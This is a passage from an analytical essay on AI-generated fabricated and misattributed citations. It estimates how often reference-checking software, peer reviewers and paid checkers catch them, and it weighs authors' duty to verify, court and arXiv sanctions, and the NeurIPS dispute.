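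*GhostCite* describes a 2024 security paper that cited a 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect tampered computer chips. Google Scholar lists the article and several papers that cite it, but the reviewers found no copy anywhere, and the volume and page numbers didn't match the journal's records. Someone who searched only Google Scholar would probably have accepted the citation. The article may be an internal document rather than an invention, but one that a chatbot invented would look the same once a few papers had cited it.

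RefChecker's rule that a work must have its own page is a partial defence, because it applies to the web search, which covers only suspicious entries. If one of the databases in step 2 lists an invented work with the same title and authors as the reference, the reference passes before the web search begins.

Errors can also start in a trusted source. *GhostCite* traced the wrong AugMix title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. In the paper's survey, 73% of respondents said they mainly used the similar button in Google Scholar to prepare references. Software that checks such an entry against its source will find a perfect match and miss the error. The safest record to compare with is the publisher's table of contents, which the reviewers also used to settle the Heimdallr case.

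### References without a flag

A person who receives a list of flagged references may stop checking the rest. Automation bias makes this likely, but nobody seems to have measured it for references. The risk is greatest for misattributed citations, because a tool that compares titles and authors will pass any citation that gets those details right.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a manuscript has 60 cited claims, ten of them misattributed, and one fabricated reference. An editor without software looks up half of the titles and reads the sources for six of the claims. If the editor recognises 90% of the fabricated references and 75% of the misattributed claims examined, and corrects them all, the average number of errors caught is

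(0.5 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1.2

Now suppose that software flags 90% of fabricated references and the editor confirms 90% of those. The catch rate for fabricated references rises from 45% to 81%. But if the editor assumes the unflagged references are sound and stops reading sources, the average number of errors caught falls from 1.2 to 0.81.

The software also saves the editor about 12 minutes of title searches. That is enough time to read the sources for about four more claims, if the flags take little time to clear. An editor who uses the time that way will catch about 2.1 errors on average.

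## Verifying the sources as a method of oversight

People told to verify the sources can catch nearly all fabricated citations or almost none, depending on who is checking. Multiplying coverage, detection rate and action rate gives rough estimates for three kinds of checker.

| Checker | Coverage | Detection rate | Action rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chatbot user | 0.3% | 64% | 100% (assumed) | 0.2% |
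| Peer reviewer | 23% | 95% (assumed) | 56% | 12% |
| Person paid to check every reference | 100% | 95% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | 90% |

The casual user's coverage comes from Pew's browsing data, in which people opened about one cited source in 300. The detection rate comes from the study in which ChatGPT users caught seven of 11 errors after checking the sources. Eleven errors is a very small sample, but coverage is so low that a different detection rate would barely change the result. Even if people opened ten times as many sources, they would catch only about 2% of the bad citations.

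The reviewer's figures come from the survey in *GhostCite*. Seven of 30 reviewers said they checked references carefully, and 56% of the answers about fake references in published papers were to contact the authors or editors. The resulting catch rate of 12% is close to the 15% of non-existent citations that disappeared between bioRxiv preprints and their journal versions, but the match may be a coincidence. With only 30 reviewers, the true share who check carefully could be from 12% to 41%, which gives a catch rate of 6% to 22%. A reviewer who is already writing a report on a manuscript probably acts more often than someone who spots a fake in a published paper.

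Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 12% chance of catching a fabricated reference, at least one would catch it 33% of the time, which is twice the measured rate. If we count only the two reviewers who frequently click on DOI links, and assume they report every fake they recognise, the estimate for three reviewers is 18%. This estimate and the 12% for a single reviewer are both near 15% despite their different assumptions, so the match with the measured rate is weak evidence for either.

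Nobody has measured the paid checker's rates, and paid staff don't always look up every citation. Deloitte's staff reviewed the references in the Australian welfare report and still missed at least a dozen bad ones. The 90% rate also applies only to fabricated citations. For misattributed ones, a detection rate of 75%, roughly that of factory inspectors, gives a catch rate of 71% if the checker can read every source. If the checker can open only 58% of the sources, as the software built by Mocan and colleagues could, the catch rate falls to 41%.

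Raising the lowest of the three factors can improve the catch rate most. For the peer reviewer, full coverage would raise it from 12% to 53%. Reporting every recognised fake would raise it to 22%, and perfect detection to only 13%. Training reviewers to recognise fabricated references would therefore achieve little unless they also looked up more references. For a paid checker who reads every source, only better detection could raise the catch rate for misattributed citations much above 71%.

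### The duty to check

Courts, publishers and AI companies mostly hold that whoever signs or uses a text must check it. ACL tells authors that AI tools don't remove their obligation to "manually confirm the existence and relevance of every cited source". AI companies advise users to verify what their models produce.

Some judges say lawyers also have a duty to check the other side's citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, according to ABA Journal, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to cases that didn't exist. The court said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases their opponents cite, and that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". It didn't punish the lawyer, who had cited no fake cases himself.

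*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers must know how well a particular tool does a particular task, verify its output accordingly, and then review and certify the result. A lawyer who finds verification too burdensome can turn down the task, work without the tool, use it only for the parts that are easy to check, or redo the work in full. The lawyer can also check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk, though that may lead to liability. Lawyers may never rely on the output without any verification or review.

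The best argument for this view is that authors can check their references with the least work. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). At 25 minutes per reference list, checking each paper once would take about 9,000 hours. If three reviewers each checked the whole list, they would spend 27,000 hours. Authors should also recognise works they have read, and they are the ones who save time by using AI.

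Most authors already accept that they have a duty to check their references, and many say they do it. In the *GhostCite* survey, 87% of AI users said they always look up a reference that an AI tool suggests, even if it looks perfect. But 41.5% of all respondents admitted pasting in reference data from the internet without checking it. The questions cover different situations, so one person can truthfully give both answers, but the researchers suspect that people overstated how carefully they check.

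### Duties that assign blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they can't. In Green's view, human oversight then gives agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and shifts the blame for errors to frontline staff. Green would instead make agencies responsible by requiring them, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that any human oversight works.

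NeurIPS illustrates Green's concern. Its board told Goldman that the conference had instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, yet at least 53 accepted papers contained fabricated citations. There might have been more without the instruction, but nobody has published a comparison. By Green's standard, a conference that relies on reviewers to catch fabricated references would have to measure how many they catch.

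Green's argument that people are incapable of oversight is weaker for fabricated references than for many government algorithms, because anyone can look up a title, while an official has no way to check whether a prediction about someone's future behaviour is right. Reviewers miss invented works mainly because they don't search for them. The argument is stronger for misattributed citations, since even a careful reader may accept a claim that goes slightly beyond its source.

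In the Delaware case, blame fell on the experienced lawyer who filed the brief, so it doesn't always fall on the most junior person. His firm escaped a penalty because it had a policy and training, even though these had not prevented the errors. This is close to the outcome Green warns about.

### Software for existence, people for support

A third view is that software and people should share the checking. Tay argues that code can confirm that a cited paper exists, but the researcher still has to check that it supports the claim. *GhostCite* recommends that conferences run automated checks on submissions and give reviewers a short summary of the riskiest citations. In its survey, 70% of respondents strongly supported automated checks and 3% opposed them.

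To reduce false alarms, Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests that authors embed in each paper the official record for every cited work that has a DOI, taken from the agency that registered the DOI. Software could then check those references against the official records directly, without guessing at titles in a PDF, and would show how many references still needed a manual check.

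Spinellis doubts that this would solve the real problem, because it can't show that a work supports a claim and because many citations mainly serve to make a paper look scholarly. Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity has no references. Spinellis therefore wants journals and conferences to require fewer references, each tied to a claim. Reducing a manuscript's cited claims from 60 to 20 would cut the checking time from three or four hours to about one.

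The saving is real only if authors drop unnecessary citations. If they delete citations for claims they keep, readers will have more trouble checking those claims. Spinellis would also replace long reviews of earlier work with an archived, AI-assisted literature search, and someone would have to check that too.

Dividing the work between software and people seems the best use of people's time, as long as they spend the time they save on reading sources. Software is cheap and fairly good at the part that reviewers skip.

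### When checking costs more than AI saves

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, suggests that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings correspondingly more verification work, so the net value is often negligible. He describes this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument lacks robust evidence and that lawyers can use AI for some parts of a file without using it for legal research.

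Whether checking cancels out the time AI saves must depend on the task. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Looking up their names at 38 seconds each takes about 20 minutes, and reading the relevant passages at four minutes each takes two hours. If AI reduces research and writing from eight hours to one, the lawyer still saves more than four and a half hours after checking everything. If the brief would have taken only three hours without AI, the saving disappears. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for short documents with many citations.

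*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the argument more generally. As computing power grows, the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification takes experts' time and some errors take a long time to show. If a report costs $100 to produce and $50 to check, checking is a third of the total. If AI cuts the production cost to $1 and checking still costs $50, checking becomes 98% of the total and the obvious place to save money.

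### Whether penalties work

Penalties are supposed to make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they have already done so in law, where attorneys check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more. That may be true of many lawyers, but a rough calculation suggests that it depends on the kind of check. A lawyer who considers only the money should check if

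cost of the check < reduction in the chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

At $300 an hour, looking up 30 case names costs about $100 and reading the passages costs $600. If either check lowers the chance of a penalty by one percentage point, the penalty must exceed $10,000 to justify the lookups and $60,000 to justify the reading.

Courts have imposed penalties on both sides of the lower threshold. The fines in *Mata v. Avianca* ($5,000) and *Noland* ($10,000) did not exceed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, an Illinois court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a Florida case led to more than $85,000 in legal fees. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a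 "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. A disciplinary referral or the loss of a client can harm a lawyer more than a fine, so the incentive is stronger than these figures suggest. Even so, the penalties probably do more to encourage lawyers to search for the case name than to read the case carefully.

There is no clear evidence that error rates fell after courts began imposing sanctions. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, and judges and opponents became more alert, so the increase doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Deterrence should lower the share of AI-assisted filings that contain fake citations, but nobody has measured that share.

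Personal experience may prompt more checking than the threat of a penalty. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who check more are also more likely to discover a fake, so the survey can't show which came first.

Scientific publishers have had less time to test penalties. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output. According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

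The main objection to the policy, reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, is that it can't be enforced. Enforcing it widely would take a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 non-existent citations, and the 16 assistants in the *GhostCite* audit needed a month to review 2,530 flagged citations. arXiv has since become busier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

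Nobody seems to have published error rates from after arXiv's ban. *Testing Our Foundations* found 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, compared with three in 2025, but those papers came out before the ban. In biomedicine, Tay reports that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The increase may be slowing, but the ban can't be the reason, because arXiv had not yet announced it.

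ACL's rejection of more than 100 papers it had already accepted is harsher in one way, because the authors lost a publication. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The rejections' effect on later submissions is also unknown.

Researchers could test the arXiv ban by extending Zhao and colleagues' analysis beyond August 2025 and comparing arXiv with a server without such a ban. If non-existent citations became less common on arXiv but not on the other server, the ban would be a likely cause. A fall would not necessarily mean that authors had become more careful about their claims, because an author who fears a ban can replace an invented reference with a real paper on the same subject without reading it. A title search would not detect this.

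### The dispute over NeurIPS's statement

Penalties also raise the question of what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from one fabricated reference. After GPTZero published its findings on NeurIPS 2025, the conference's board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". In the full statement, which Goldman published, the board suggested that some authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

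In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that an invented reference is as serious as an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. She thinks this is true regardless of how many there are or whether the main conclusions are correct. She accepts that accidents happen. Just before a deadline, a friend asked a language model to reformat a complete list of correct citations, and the model added a non-existent paper with the friend as an author. But she thinks authors who leave no time to check such output aren't making accuracy a priority. She cares less about whether NeurIPS retracts or corrects the 2025 papers than about whether it tolerates such errors in future.

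Some people think the references themselves matter less. Spinellis quotes a colleague who calls hallucinated references "very much typos". A commenter on Jessica's post suggests that many researchers see citations as a formality, and that how serious a fake one is should depend on the statement it supports.

NeurIPS is right that a false reference doesn't make a proof wrong. Readers can ignore one that supports a background remark and still rely on the result. But if the paper's method or main comparison depends on the cited work, the paper is missing part of its evidence.

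Jessica and Dietterich have a stronger case when they treat the reference as evidence of carelessness. Dietterich argues that authors who didn't check AI output have given readers reason not to "trust anything in the paper". That goes too far when a formatting tool corrupted a single reference, but fabrications tend to appear in weaker manuscripts, as arXiv's rejected submissions showed. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI, though AI detectors can wrongly flag human writing.

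A fabricated reference is a good reason to examine the paper's claims more closely, as well as the rest of its references. A conference could ask the authors for the cited work, reject the paper if an important claim depends on a source that doesn't exist, and allow a correction if the mistake is isolated and minor. This would take more work than automatic rejection, and authors might take more chances if they expected to be able to fix mistakes later.

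### Work that has no index

References are unusually easy to check because databases list most existing works. Zhao and colleagues argue in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that science is probably the best case for catching AI errors, since it also has strong citation norms and several layers of review. A policy memo or clinical note may contain a false statement that readers can't catch by searching an index. Zhao and colleagues measured only references, but they expect errors in such documents to be more common, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected.

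Medicine may be an exception. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* argues that doctors still review AI-written notes properly because mistakes could harm patients. That risk gives doctors a reason to read the notes, but they may still miss a plausible error.

The experiments with planted errors suggest how much an index helps. Without one, a supervisor has to find errors mostly by reading. Proofreaders caught 39% of errors of meaning, and peer reviewers reported about 30% of the major flaws in a paper. A supervisor who read everything and acted on every error noticed would therefore catch roughly 30% to 40%, compared with 90% for the paid reference checker. The tasks differ, so the gap could be larger or smaller, but telling supervisors to read more carefully is unlikely to close it.

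Organisations could instead have AI produce work whose sources are easier to look up. *GhostCite* recommends that AI tools attach an identifier or link to each reference and report when they can't find a source. Similarly, a tool that writes clinical notes could link each statement to the test result or the part of the conversation it came from. Software could confirm that the linked record exists, and the doctor would only have to judge whether it supports the statement. Links won't reveal what the tool left out, and some work, such as a judgement about which policy to adopt, has no record to link to. *From Process to Evidence* would allow a lawyer either to redo such work in full or to do without the tool.

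An organisation that still relies on human review could measure how well it works by planting known errors in some of the documents, as airports test screeners with images of weapons. A hospital, for example, could add a wrong dose to 50 test notes, count how many the reviewers correct, and make sure none of the notes reaches a patient's file. This would measure the catch rate only for wrong doses, and reviewers might do much worse on errors nobody had thought to plant.
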